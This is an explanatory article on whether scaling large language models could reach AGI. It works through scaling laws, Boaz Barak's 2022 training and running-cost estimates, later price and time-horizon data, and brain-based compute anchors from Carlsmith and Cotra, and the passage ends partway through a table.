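# Could scaling current AI systems reach artificial general intelligence? The rough calculations and what they depend on

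## The question and the quantities it is measured in

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do most of the intellectual work people do, rather than a single task such as chess or translation. Today's strongest AI systems grew out of large language models, which are neural networks that learn from very large bodies of text to predict what comes next. Since 2020 their makers have improved them largely by scaling, which means training larger networks on more data with more computing power. Some researchers think enough scaling would produce AGI, and others think a new idea is also needed.

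In the 2022 blog post *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak complained that the claim that scale is enough is hard to argue with until someone says how much scale. He called his calculations very rough, but hoped they would move the debate towards "quantitative questions that have numerical answers". Other researchers have attempted the same thing with different methods. They estimate how much scale AGI would need, compare it with the scale of existing systems, and ask how much money, data and time it would require to close the gap.

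### Parameters, tokens, FLOP and loss

A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and training consists of setting them. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Chip makers quote speeds in FLOP per second, but a training run is measured by the total number of FLOP it uses.

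A simple rule connects the three. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived it by counting operations. Running a model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much again. Two plus four makes six, so for N parameters and D tokens the training compute C is

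C ≈ 6 × N × D

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, its training took about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. This rule leaves out some computation that grows with the length of text the model processes at once, but the error is usually small. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) counted every operation for six models of up to 6.8 billion parameters, and their totals were within about 10% of the rule's estimates.

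Many current models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only part of the network. For these models, the compute formula should include only the parameters active for each token. The larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. Using the total in the formula would overstate the compute about 33-fold. Estimates that express the distance to AGI in parameters, as some early ones did, are therefore hard to compare with the models of 2026.

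Loss measures how well a model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to the fourth. The loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, and the loss for a test text is the average over all its tokens. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one in ten gives 2.30, and a probability of one gives zero. No model can reach zero on real text, since plenty of words could follow "I really like".

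### The scaling law and compute-optimal training

Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls along smooth curves, called power laws, as parameters, data or compute grow, so long as neither of the other two is holding the model back. The trends held over more than six orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). They were also shallow: doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. Hoffmann and colleagues, working at DeepMind, then fitted a formula that most later estimates have borrowed:

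L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have because text is partly unpredictable. The term with N is the loss added by the model's finite size, because even a perfectly trained network of that size does worse than the ideal predictor. The term with D is the loss added by finite training, since the model sees only a sample of text and takes a limited number of steps. These two terms together are the reducible loss. Fitting the formula to more than 400 training runs gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, though later researchers have refitted the constants and dispute some of these values.

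Putting three models of the period into the formula shows how it behaves. Gopher and Chinchilla are both DeepMind models.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute by the 6ND rule | Parameter term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 0.06 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
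| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

More than four fifths of Gopher's reducible loss comes from the data term, so extra parameters could do little to lower it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, calls such a model data-limited. Chinchilla used roughly the same compute, but it was a quarter of the size and was trained on almost five times as much text. The formula gives it a lower loss, and it also did better in practice, scoring 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

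Compute-optimal training means finding the best such split. With compute fixed, adding parameters leaves fewer tokens to train on, so the penalty for limited model size shrinks while the penalty for limited data grows. Their sum is lowest somewhere between the extremes. Kaplan and colleagues had put that point far towards large models, recommending a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times more data for ten times the compute. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed this partly to the earlier experiments' use of one fixed training length and schedule for every model. Using three methods, they found each time that parameters and data should grow about equally, by a little over three times each for ten times the compute.

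The resulting rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio at which Chinchilla itself was trained. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that when α and β are nearly equal, the optimal ratio hardly depends on the compute budget, so one number can serve for all budgets. The number 20 is only approximate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes it as a calibration against real runs that does not follow cleanly from the fitted constants. The original paper supports this, since its three methods give 21, 27 and 94 trillion tokens for a model of one trillion parameters. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, notes that other groups have confirmed that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, and that one of them found a lower ratio to be best with higher-quality data.

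Developers have since gone well beyond 20 tokens per parameter. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so a company that expects heavy use will train one on much more data than the 20-token rule would give. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, lists 39 tokens per parameter for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B in 2024. For the Chinese models, it lists 400 per active parameter for DeepSeek-V3 and 484 for Kimi K2. By August 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, recent models with downloadable weights were trained on about 20 times as much data per parameter as the 2022 work recommended. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) argues that the extra training is the right choice when the compute budget must cover both training and repeated attempts at each question.

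A compute figure in the AGI calculations therefore doesn't determine the amount of data. At 20 tokens per parameter, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is enough to train a model with about 2 trillion parameters on 41 trillion tokens. The same compute at 400 tokens per parameter is enough for about 460 billion active parameters and 180 trillion tokens.

With the 2022 exponents, the formula implies that halving the parameter term takes nearly 8 times the parameters and halving the data term takes about 12 times the data. Halving the reducible loss therefore takes roughly 90 times the compute. No theory guarantees that the curve will continue. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls a scaling law a local empirical model, which may have a different slope in a different regime. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their own laws would contradict each other at around 10²⁴ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and concluded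 that the laws must fail at or before that point. The largest training runs now use hundreds of times that much compute. The revised law of 2022 removed the contradiction, but the earlier problem is a reason to be cautious about extending a fitted line by many orders of magnitude.

### From a gap to a date

Nearly all the estimates share one template. Divide the required scale by the present scale, take the logarithm to base ten, and the result is a gap in orders of magnitude. Divide the gap by the yearly growth, also in orders of magnitude, and the result is a time:

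years = log₁₀(required scale ÷ present scale) ÷ yearly growth

The largest known training run, by Epoch AI's count, is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. If AGI needed 10³⁰ FLOP, a figure chosen only for illustration, the gap would be a factor of 2,000, or 3.3 orders of magnitude, and would close in 4.7 years at that rate. A requirement ten times higher would add only 1.4 years, so as long as this growth lasts, even a large error in the required compute has a small effect on the date.

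Growth in training compute may not last, because money, data and hardware are limited. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, so another 4.7 years at that rate would make the largest run about 360 times as expensive as today's. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic alone was spending on compute at a rate of close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. Its spending is growing fourfold a year, and four more years of such growth would bring it to about $10 trillion a year. The amount of data needed grows more slowly, with the square root of compute under compute-optimal training, but 2,000 times as much compute would still require about 45 times as much text.

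The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, while the compute used in the largest training runs grows 5-fold. The leading laboratories have outpaced chip supply by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which Epoch AI expected in May 2026 to become harder within a few years. They have also trained for longer, which accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI estimates that the longest sensible run is about nine months, and on the current trend runs will reach that length around 2027. If growth in training compute fell to 2.5-fold a year, the increase in the example would take a little over eight years instead of 4.7.

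The template needs five inputs: a definition of AGI, a required scale, the present scale, the growth rates, and a link from loss to ability. The present scale and past growth are easier to establish than the rest because they can be measured, although laboratories do not publish the compute of every model.

Barak distinguished four meanings of AGI and based his calculation on a system that works as well as an above-average employee in many remote-only jobs. Below, AGI has that meaning unless a source defines it differently. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, from 2023, objects that the usual definitions don't specify whether the machine must surpass the median person, the top tenth or everyone. It instead uses the term transformative AI, which it defines by its effects, chiefly a year in which gross world product exceeds its previous peak by 30%. A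 system could meet Barak's definition years before gross world product grew that much, so estimates based on the two definitions can give different dates even if they assume the same technical progress.

Most of the other inputs depend on the link from loss to ability. A scaling law predicts a model's loss, which doesn't directly measure how well the model can do useful work. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues wrote that researchers would have to find out whether lower loss brings better performance on useful tasks, and warned that smooth progress in loss might hide abrupt changes in what models can do. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) builds its estimate around this missing step. Raschka, looking at OpenAI's recent models, finds that loss still tracks perceived real-world performance surprisingly well. That is encouraging for the method, but we still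 don't know from it which loss corresponds to a competent remote worker.

### Scaling alone, or scaling with better algorithms

The sources often answer one of two questions. The first is whether AGI could come from scaling alone, with developers simply enlarging systems built by a known method. The second is whether it could come from scaling plus better algorithms, which is closer to where the field is heading, since researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less compute. Barak assumed for the calculation that scale is enough, but concluded that generally useful AI is probably achievable but will take more than scale. Barnett and Besiroglu estimate the compute that would suffice with the algorithms of their day, and account for algorithmic progress only when they convert that estimate into a date.

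Counting algorithmic progress shortens the estimate. If better algorithms halved the compute needed every year, they would add 0.3 orders of magnitude a year to the 0.7 from larger runs, and the gap in the example would close in 3.3 years instead of 4.7. Researchers call the combined quantity effective compute. It is measured relative to the algorithms of a base year, so a requirement stated in terms of 2022 algorithms overstates the compute a developer would need in 2026. *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 forum post, guesses that algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of overall progress. If that is anywhere near right, a calculation that holds algorithms fixed should be read as an upper bound on the compute required.

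The two questions may also be connected. Epoch AI's compute-based framework tentatively suggests that progress in algorithms may depend on progress in hardware, because some methods start to work only on large models and testing new ones takes a great deal of compute. If so, a slowdown in scaling would slow the algorithms as well, and an estimate that adds the two growth rates as though they were independent would overestimate progress when money or chips run short.

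## Barak's 2022 estimate from parameters and cost

Barak wrote his post in June 2022, when GPT-3 was two years old and the largest language model he discussed was Google's PaLM, with about half a trillion parameters. He measured scale in parameters and worked out the costs from there. Since people use "AGI" for very different things, he first had to choose which of them to price. He listed four meanings:

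1. A system that passes tests, such as a perfect score on the SAT (the American university entrance exam) and on IQ tests, and a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell the machine from a person.
2. A system that can work as an above-average employee in many industries, limited to remote-only jobs to keep robotics out of the question.
3. AI deployed so widely that it replaces a large fraction of workers or radically changes what they do.
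4. More extreme scenarios, such as consciousness, malice or superintelligence.

Barak considered passing tests a "parlor trick". Early AI researchers had wrongly assumed that a program able to become world chess champion would have to be generally intelligent, and he thought a high exam score was no better evidence of general intelligence than good chess. He considered the extreme scenarios too speculative to quantify. That left the capable worker and mass deployment, which any more extreme scenario would have to pass through anyway.

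Barak used training cost for the capable worker, because one working system would show that it was possible, and running cost for mass deployment, because every hour of replaced labour is an hour of running the model. He called this division optimistic and unrealistic, since a proof of concept can precede real use by many years. A Google car passed a driving test in 2012, but self-driving cars were still not in significant use ten years later. He also suggested two rough limits. Developers might never build a system that cost more than $100 billion to train (the Large Hadron Collider cost less than $5 billion), and a system that cost $1,000 an hour to run was unlikely to replace people at scale.

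### From four considerations to 10–100 trillion parameters

The argument for a much larger model begins with the way errors compound. A model that answers 95% of questions correctly is excellent at answering questions. But if a job has 20 steps and the model has a 5% chance of getting each one wrong, it gets through all of them only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), and through 100 steps less than 1% of the time. At 99% accuracy per step, the figures are 82% and 37%. Barak thought that cutting the error rate by a factor of k would multiply the required scale by k^a, with a greater than one, but he gave no value for a. Going from 95% to 99% accuracy cuts errors fivefold, which would take 25 times the scale if a were 2 and 125 times if a were 3. The calculation also assumes that any error makes the whole job fail, although a worker who notices a mistake can often go back and fix it.

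Barak next considered memory. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at once, about three pages of text. This limit is called the context window, and a model with a small one can draw on little of its earlier work. In the standard transformer, the network design behind large language models, computation and memory grow with the square of the context length. Barak therefore reckoned that a window 100 times longer would need a model 10,000 times the size. He added that the number of learned parameters need not rise and that some newer designs came close to linear growth. This estimate therefore concerns the computation and memory needed for each run, not the number of parameters.

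BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, scores models from 0 for guessing to 100 for roughly expert performance. On many tasks, the models of 2022 scored below 20. On one group of tasks, the score had risen about four points for each tenfold increase in parameters. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 would take a 10¹⁵-fold increase in parameters. But the largest PaLM models had improved faster than the trend, and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein roughly estimated that 1 to 10 trillion parameters would be enough for expert performance on 80% of the tasks. Barak concluded that solving the benchmark would take at least ten times PaLM's size, or about 5 trillion parameters. The same data therefore support a factor of ten or a factor of 10¹⁵, depending on which part of the curve one extends.

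Finally, Barak compared existing models with the human brain. He quoted an estimate that the brain has 100 trillion parameters, 100 to 1,000 times as many as those models, though he thought the figure was hand-wavy.

He arrived at "at least 10-100" from all this and called the estimate extremely rough. The forum post *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate by Boaz Barak*, a reader's summary, says it is unclear how the separate considerations lead to that range. The complaint is fair because no formula combines them.

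Barak's range of 10 to 100 is also ambiguous. He introduces X as the factor by which current models must grow, then uses it for the new model's size in trillions of parameters. His own summary says 10 to 100 trillion, so the second meaning is the one to use. The reader took him to mean 10 to 100 times the size of GPT-3, which would be only 1.75 to 17.5 trillion parameters. Because training cost grows with the square of size, the two interpretations differ in cost by a factor of 30 or more.

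### The training sum, in dollars and in FLOP

For the cost of training, Barak rounded GPT-3 to 100 billion parameters and took $5 million as its price, the bottom of a range of estimates that went up to $20 million. Since the number of tokens should grow in step with the parameters, doubling the size multiplies the cost by four. A model of X trillion parameters is 10X times as large as this rounded GPT-3 and costs 100X² times as much:

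- 10 trillion parameters: 100 × 10² × $5 million = $50 billion
- 100 trillion parameters: 100 × 100² × $5 million = $5 trillion

The smaller model comes in under his $100 billion limit and the larger one is fifty times over it.

There are two ways to convert these models' sizes to FLOP for comparison with later estimates. One is to multiply GPT-3's training compute, about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, by the same factors as the cost. The other is to apply the 6ND rule with 20 tokens per parameter, the compute-optimal ratio.

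| | 10 trillion parameters | 100 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Barak's training cost | $50 billion | $5 trillion |
| Compute, scaled up from GPT-3 | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Compute at 20 tokens per parameter | 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Tokens at that ratio | 200 trillion | 2,000 trillion |

The second method gives four times as much compute because it assumes four times as much data. In a side calculation, Barak divided GPT-3's $5 million cost by 500 billion tokens. With his figure of 100 billion parameters, that is five tokens per parameter, and multiplying both by the same factor keeps the ratio at five. (GPT-3's true ratio was below two, but the product of its parameters and tokens is almost the same, so his rounding hardly affects its compute.) Yet he specified that the new model, like Chinchilla, would be fully trained for its size, which requires the larger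 amount of compute. At his price per FLOP, the larger model would then cost about $20 trillion and the smaller one about $200 billion, so this correction alone puts the smaller model over his limit.

Four years after Barak's estimate, the largest known training run stands at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The compute-optimal version of his smaller model would need 24 times as much compute, and that of the larger model 2,400 times as much. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach those levels in about two and five years, respectively. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute at close to $40 billion a year. At that rate, the company spends Barak's $50 billion in about fifteen months, although that money pays for much more than one training run.

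### The cost of an hour's work

Barak's estimate of running costs assumed that producing one token takes about one FLOP per parameter. That is half the usual figure, but the difference disappears in his rounding. An Nvidia A100 chip cost about $1 an hour to rent, and at its advertised speed it could produce about a million tokens an hour from a model with one trillion parameters. Barak didn't trust the advertised speed. Nvidia's own measurements on a small language model implied about 7,200 runs an hour for a trillion-parameter model, and OpenAI's prices for GPT-3 implied an even lower figure. He settled on 10,000/X tokens per dollar for a model with X trillion parameters, and called even that optimistic.

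He then estimated the number of tokens in an hour of human work from the rate of speech. People speak about 150 words, or 200 tokens, a minute, which is roughly 10,000 tokens an hour. At 10,000/X tokens per dollar for a model of X trillion parameters, an hour of speech costs $X, so a model of 10 trillion parameters would cost about $10 an hour.

But workers also think before they speak, and a system might have to make several attempts and choose the best. AlphaCode, a DeepMind program for programming contests, generated millions of candidate solutions and submitted ten. Barak guessed that workplace tasks would need 10 to 100 attempts, which raises the total to between 10⁵ and 10⁶ tokens an hour and the cost to between $10X and $100X. For 10 trillion parameters that is $100 to $1,000 an hour, which he considered already tight. For 100 trillion it is $1,000 to $10,000, which he considered too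 much. This multiplier covers only the repeated attempts, so silent thought would raise the cost further. The reader's summary gives his conclusion as $10 to $100 an hour, and the reader was puzzled that the steps gave $100 to $10,000. The steps were right, but the summary had left out the X.

Today's models work at about the pace he assumed. TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), an entry in a software directory, lists an output speed of 98 tokens a second for Anthropic's top generally available model, or about 350,000 tokens an hour, which is in the middle of his range. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so an hour of uninterrupted writing costs about $14. The optional fast mode is up to 2.5 times faster at twice the price per token, so an hour of writing in that mode costs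 up to $71.

Reading can cost more than writing, because an agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps) may reread its earlier work at every step. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026) lists the same two prices for OpenAI's top model, and a lower price of $0.40 per million tokens for input that the system has kept from an earlier request. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps an hour and reads 200,000 tokens at each step. The reading costs $160 at the full price and $8 at the reduced one. With the same $14 for writing, the total for the hour is between $22 and $174.

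Most of that range lies below the $100 to $1,000 that Barak calculated for his smaller model, and all of it is far below the $1,000 he thought would rule out wide use. But these are prices for an hour of the machine's time, which may yield more or less than an hour of a person's work. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, whose figures TrustList reproduces, spent $26.54 per task when it ran Fable 5.2 through its index of benchmarks. A buyer who needed ten attempts at each task would pay ten times as much.

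Token prices for the best models have fallen less than one might expect. In 2022 OpenAI charged 6 cents per thousand tokens for GPT-3, or $60 per million, for both input and output. The best models of late 2026 cost a third less for output and about a seventh as much for input. But prices for a fixed level of ability have fallen much faster. In *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025), Barak writes that once a model reaches some level of ability, the price of that level falls by a factor of ten or more each year. A buyer can therefore pay much less for the same quality, or roughly the 2022 price for a far better model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also reports better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, which lowers the cost of a task even at the same price per token.

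### Parameters, memory and errors in 2026

Both of Barak's calculations assume that a model uses all its parameters for every token, but mixture-of-experts models use only some of them. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model uses about 3%. A 10-trillion-parameter model with the same proportion would have about 306 billion active, which would reduce his estimated running cost from $100–$1,000 an hour to about $3–$30. Training it on 200 trillion tokens would take 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than the largest run so far. Developers could therefore reach the lower end of his parameter range with less compute than he estimated. Such a model might be less capable than the one he had in mind, since a parameter that is active 3% of the time presumably contributes less than one that is always in use. Barak had written that a way to train large models with compute below the square of their size could be crucial, and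 sparse models partly achieve this.

Context windows have grown far more than the hundredfold increase in Barak's example. According to TrustList, GPT-6.2 Astra has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, which is about 500 times GPT-3's and enough for some 1,500 pages. Under the quadratic rule, a window that size would have required a model 260,000 times larger than GPT-3, so this part of the 2022 argument was much too pessimistic. OpenAI still charges more for long inputs. Above 272,000 input tokens, the input price doubles and the output price rises by half.

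Even this window holds much less than a year of work. At the speed of human speech, a million tokens is about two working weeks, and a model writing 98 tokens a second would fill the window in three hours. For longer work, an agent has to rely on notes and summaries, much like the letter to a future self that Barak described. How well a system keeps its earlier thinking can greatly affect its performance. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with no change in size, scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

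The best evidence on compounding errors comes from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, Barak gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability and 26 minutes at 80%. If each minute of work carried the same chance of a fatal error, the 80% figure would be 44 minutes. GPT-5 therefore drops to 80% reliability on shorter tasks than simple compounding would imply, perhaps because tasks of equal length vary in difficulty.

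Barak also reports that the 80% horizon doubles about as fast as the 50% horizon, which he rounds to every six months. Going from 26 minutes to 2 hours 17 minutes takes 2.4 doublings, so at that pace a model would reach 80% reliability on tasks of a given length about 14 months after reaching 50%. In 2022 he had expected reliability to require a disproportionate increase in scale, but these figures suggest a fixed delay, at least up to 80%. They don't establish how long the delay is for 99%, the level in his original example.

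Horizons have lengthened quickly since then. The newsletter writer akimakimov reports in *AGI Progress Journal* a horizon of 14.5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, six times the figure for GPT-5. In mid-January 2026, a METR researcher made forecasts for the year. A month later, the researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that the software engineering forecasts already felt much too conservative.

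### Thinking time in place of size

An early commenter on Barak's post disputed that AGI needs a particular model size. The commenter wrote that a model can also improve by doing more computation when it answers, for instance by reasoning step by step or by generating many answers and filtering them. AlphaCode had improved with the logarithm of model size and with the logarithm of the compute spent on each problem. So a range of combinations would work, from large models that answer at once to smaller ones that think for longer. Barak replied that smaller models might be enough for restricted domains like coding, but that open-ended tasks would need the large model, and he cited the compute-optimal training results. The commenter answered that those results concern only the training budget, and that people also take longer over harder problems.

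Barak's estimate of running cost included extra computation for thought and repeated attempts, but he added this to the cost of an already very large model and did not reduce the model's required size to account for it. In his formulas, running cost is proportional to size times tokens, and training cost is proportional to the square of size. A model a tenth as large that writes ten times as many tokens would therefore cost the same to run but a hundredth as much to train, or $500 million instead of $50 billion. It remains unclear how much of the larger model's ability the extra tokens can replace.

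In mathematics, new techniques replaced a great deal of scale. A commenter on *The shape of AGI*, Barak's 2023 sequel, recalled that a research group had tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 in 2021 on MATH, a set of competition problems. The models scored below 7%, and the group estimated that reaching 40% without better algorithms would take 10³⁵ parameters, nearly 24 orders of magnitude more than GPT-3 had. Two years later, GPT-4 scored 73% by reasoning step by step, checking its own work and using a tool to run code. The commenter credited scale, because those skills appear only in large models. Barak agreed that scale unlocks such skills, but saw the techniques as the kind of new idea that progress would continue to need.

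The 2022 commenter was right about the direction. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* describes OpenAI's o1 and o3 as the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. By late 2026 this had become standard, and neither GPT-6.2 Astra nor Claude Fable 5.2 lets users turn the reasoning off. Barak's exception for coding is also weaker now, since developers sell the same reasoning models for general office work. However, thinking time has limits as a substitute. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists among its main points that "Inference scaling wasn't as big as believed".

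### Whether current systems qualify

AI systems have largely met the definition of AGI that is based on passing tests. AGI Society compared GPT-6 Astra with the tests researchers have proposed over the years, though for Turing's imitation game it relies on evidence from earlier GPT models. Astra itself scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Barak had said in advance that such results would be a poor guide to general usefulness.

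It is harder to judge whether AI matches the capable worker in Barak's definition. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society points out that neither gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Results are mixed on the benchmarks closest to office work. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores don't show how it compares with an above-average employee, who would also fail some of the tasks. 80,000 Hours adds that AI "still struggles to run a business", though Barak's definition doesn't require a worker to do that. On this evidence, current systems can do much of the work in some remote jobs, especially software development,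 but haven't been shown to do so in "many industries".

### Barak's later writing

Barak has not published a revised parameter count. In *The shape of AGI* he wrote that the amount of compute needed for AGI is unknown. He still thought ability rises with the logarithm of compute, so that each tenfold increase adds a similar step. GPT-4 had used an estimated 100 times the compute of GPT-3.5, and he compared the improvement to the difference between a high-school and a college student. He expected the compute available for a given investment, counting better algorithms, to grow tenfold every five to ten years. Barak and Edelman implied a similar pace in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, where they expected AI to surpass human performance in fields including software engineering "over the next few decades".

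By November 2025 he was working with much faster rates. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* replaces parameters with time horizons, the lengths of task that models can handle. He considers the horizon for real work very uncertain, because benchmark tasks are tidier than real ones, but he thinks its growth rate is better known. He then asks what that growth would mean for mass deployment, the third meaning on his 2022 list. If the share of an industry's tasks that take longer than a given time is inversely proportional to that time, each doubling of the horizon halves the share of tasks left to people. With a doubling every six months, AI would go from handling half of the tasks to 31 out of 32 in two years.

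He calls that assumption extremely aggressive because it ignores how slowly firms adopt what is technically possible, and because automation has advanced at a steady few percent a year over the past 80 years. The obstacle is no longer the cost he calculated in 2022. He writes that if prices keep falling tenfold a year, the cost of having AI do a job could become insignificant within a year of the job's automation.

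Barak's concern about reliability has held up better than his concern about cost. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), he writes that capabilities are still improving exponentially, perhaps with the curve starting to bend upward as AI helps to develop AI. But he says models remain far from the reliability and security that high-stakes uses require.

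## Estimates from the human brain and evolution

Barak's comparison with the brain was one of his four considerations, but other researchers have based whole estimates on the same comparison. They start from the fact that a human brain does general intellectual work with a finite number of operations per second, after a finite period of learning, so some finite amount of computation must be enough. They calculate the required scale from estimates of the brain's speed and learning period, so it doesn't depend on how today's models score on tests.

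The brain only shows that this amount is enough for something organised like a brain. Engineers might need far more without the right design, or less with a better one. Most arguments over these estimates are about the size of that difference.

### The brain's operations per second

Later work relies most on *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. His main method was to count the signals that brain cells pass to each other across junctions called synapses. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each carries 0.1 to 1 signals a second, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second for the whole brain.

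He also checked this range by scaling up from a part of the brain that machines can already imitate, such as the visual cortex, and by calculating an upper limit from the brain's energy supply and the least energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10%. He stressed that neuroscientists have reached no consensus, and that the figures depend on having the right software, "which may be very hard to create".

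By his best guess, the hardware already existed. In 2020, a $10,000 Nvidia chip ran at about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost around $1 billion, ran at 4 × 10¹⁷. In machine learning, training produces the software and takes far more computation than running it. Estimating the computation needed for training was therefore the harder problem.

### Cotra's six anchors

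In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a "transformative model" with the algorithms of 2020. She defined this as a model whose copies would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which she took to mean roughly tenfold faster economic growth. She made six estimates, which she called biological anchors, each based on a different idea of what "training" a brain involved.

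The human lifetime anchor is the simplest. It takes Carlsmith's figure for the brain's speed and multiplies it by the time a person needs to reach peak productivity, about 32 years or a billion seconds:

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

That is only three times the training compute of GPT-3. Cotra thought it was much too low for machines, because GPT-3 had already been trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text, and babies may be born with knowledge from evolution. She also cited a brief comparison by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, which found that human-made devices tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture as their natural counterparts. She "somewhat arbitrarily" raised the median by a factor of 1,000, to 10²⁷ FLOP.

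She then adjusted the estimate for what companies could already afford. AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the video game StarCraft, had used about 10²³ FLOP at a cost of around $1 million. If that little compute were enough, some company would presumably have built a transformative model already. She therefore ruled out values below 10²³ FLOP and gave less probability to those up to 10²⁷, which moved the median of the lifetime anchor to 10²⁸.

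The evolution anchor is an estimate of the computation performed by all nervous systems since the first neurons appeared some 600 million years (about 10¹⁶ seconds) ago. Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10⁴ FLOP per second, and that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. These assumptions give a total of 10²⁵ FLOP per second, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over the whole period.

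The three neural-network anchors use the brain only to set the size of the model. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of human-speed thought, ten times Carlsmith's figure. At the ratio of computation to parameters usual in neural networks, it would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, three times the number Barak quoted for the brain. Its training compute is then

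training FLOP = F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8

F is the FLOP per second of thought and P is the number of parameters. She extrapolated from existing systems that the model must learn from 1,700 × P^0.8 data points. H is the effective horizon length, or how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. H is about a second for predicting the next word, and she put it at an hour for learning to master unfamiliar video games.

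With 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the model needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points. If each takes 8.8 hours, or 32,000 seconds, training takes 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Cotra used a range of values for each input, and her median for this case was lower, at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

The genome anchor keeps the brain's computing speed but sets the number of parameters to the number of bytes in the human genome, 750 million. It assumes that evolution produced a compact set of instructions for growing a brain, and that researchers might do the same. Each data point would then last from one to 32 years, because whether a genetic change was good became clear only after a lifetime.

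| Anchor | What it counts as training | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | About 32 seconds per data point | 10³¹ | 20% |
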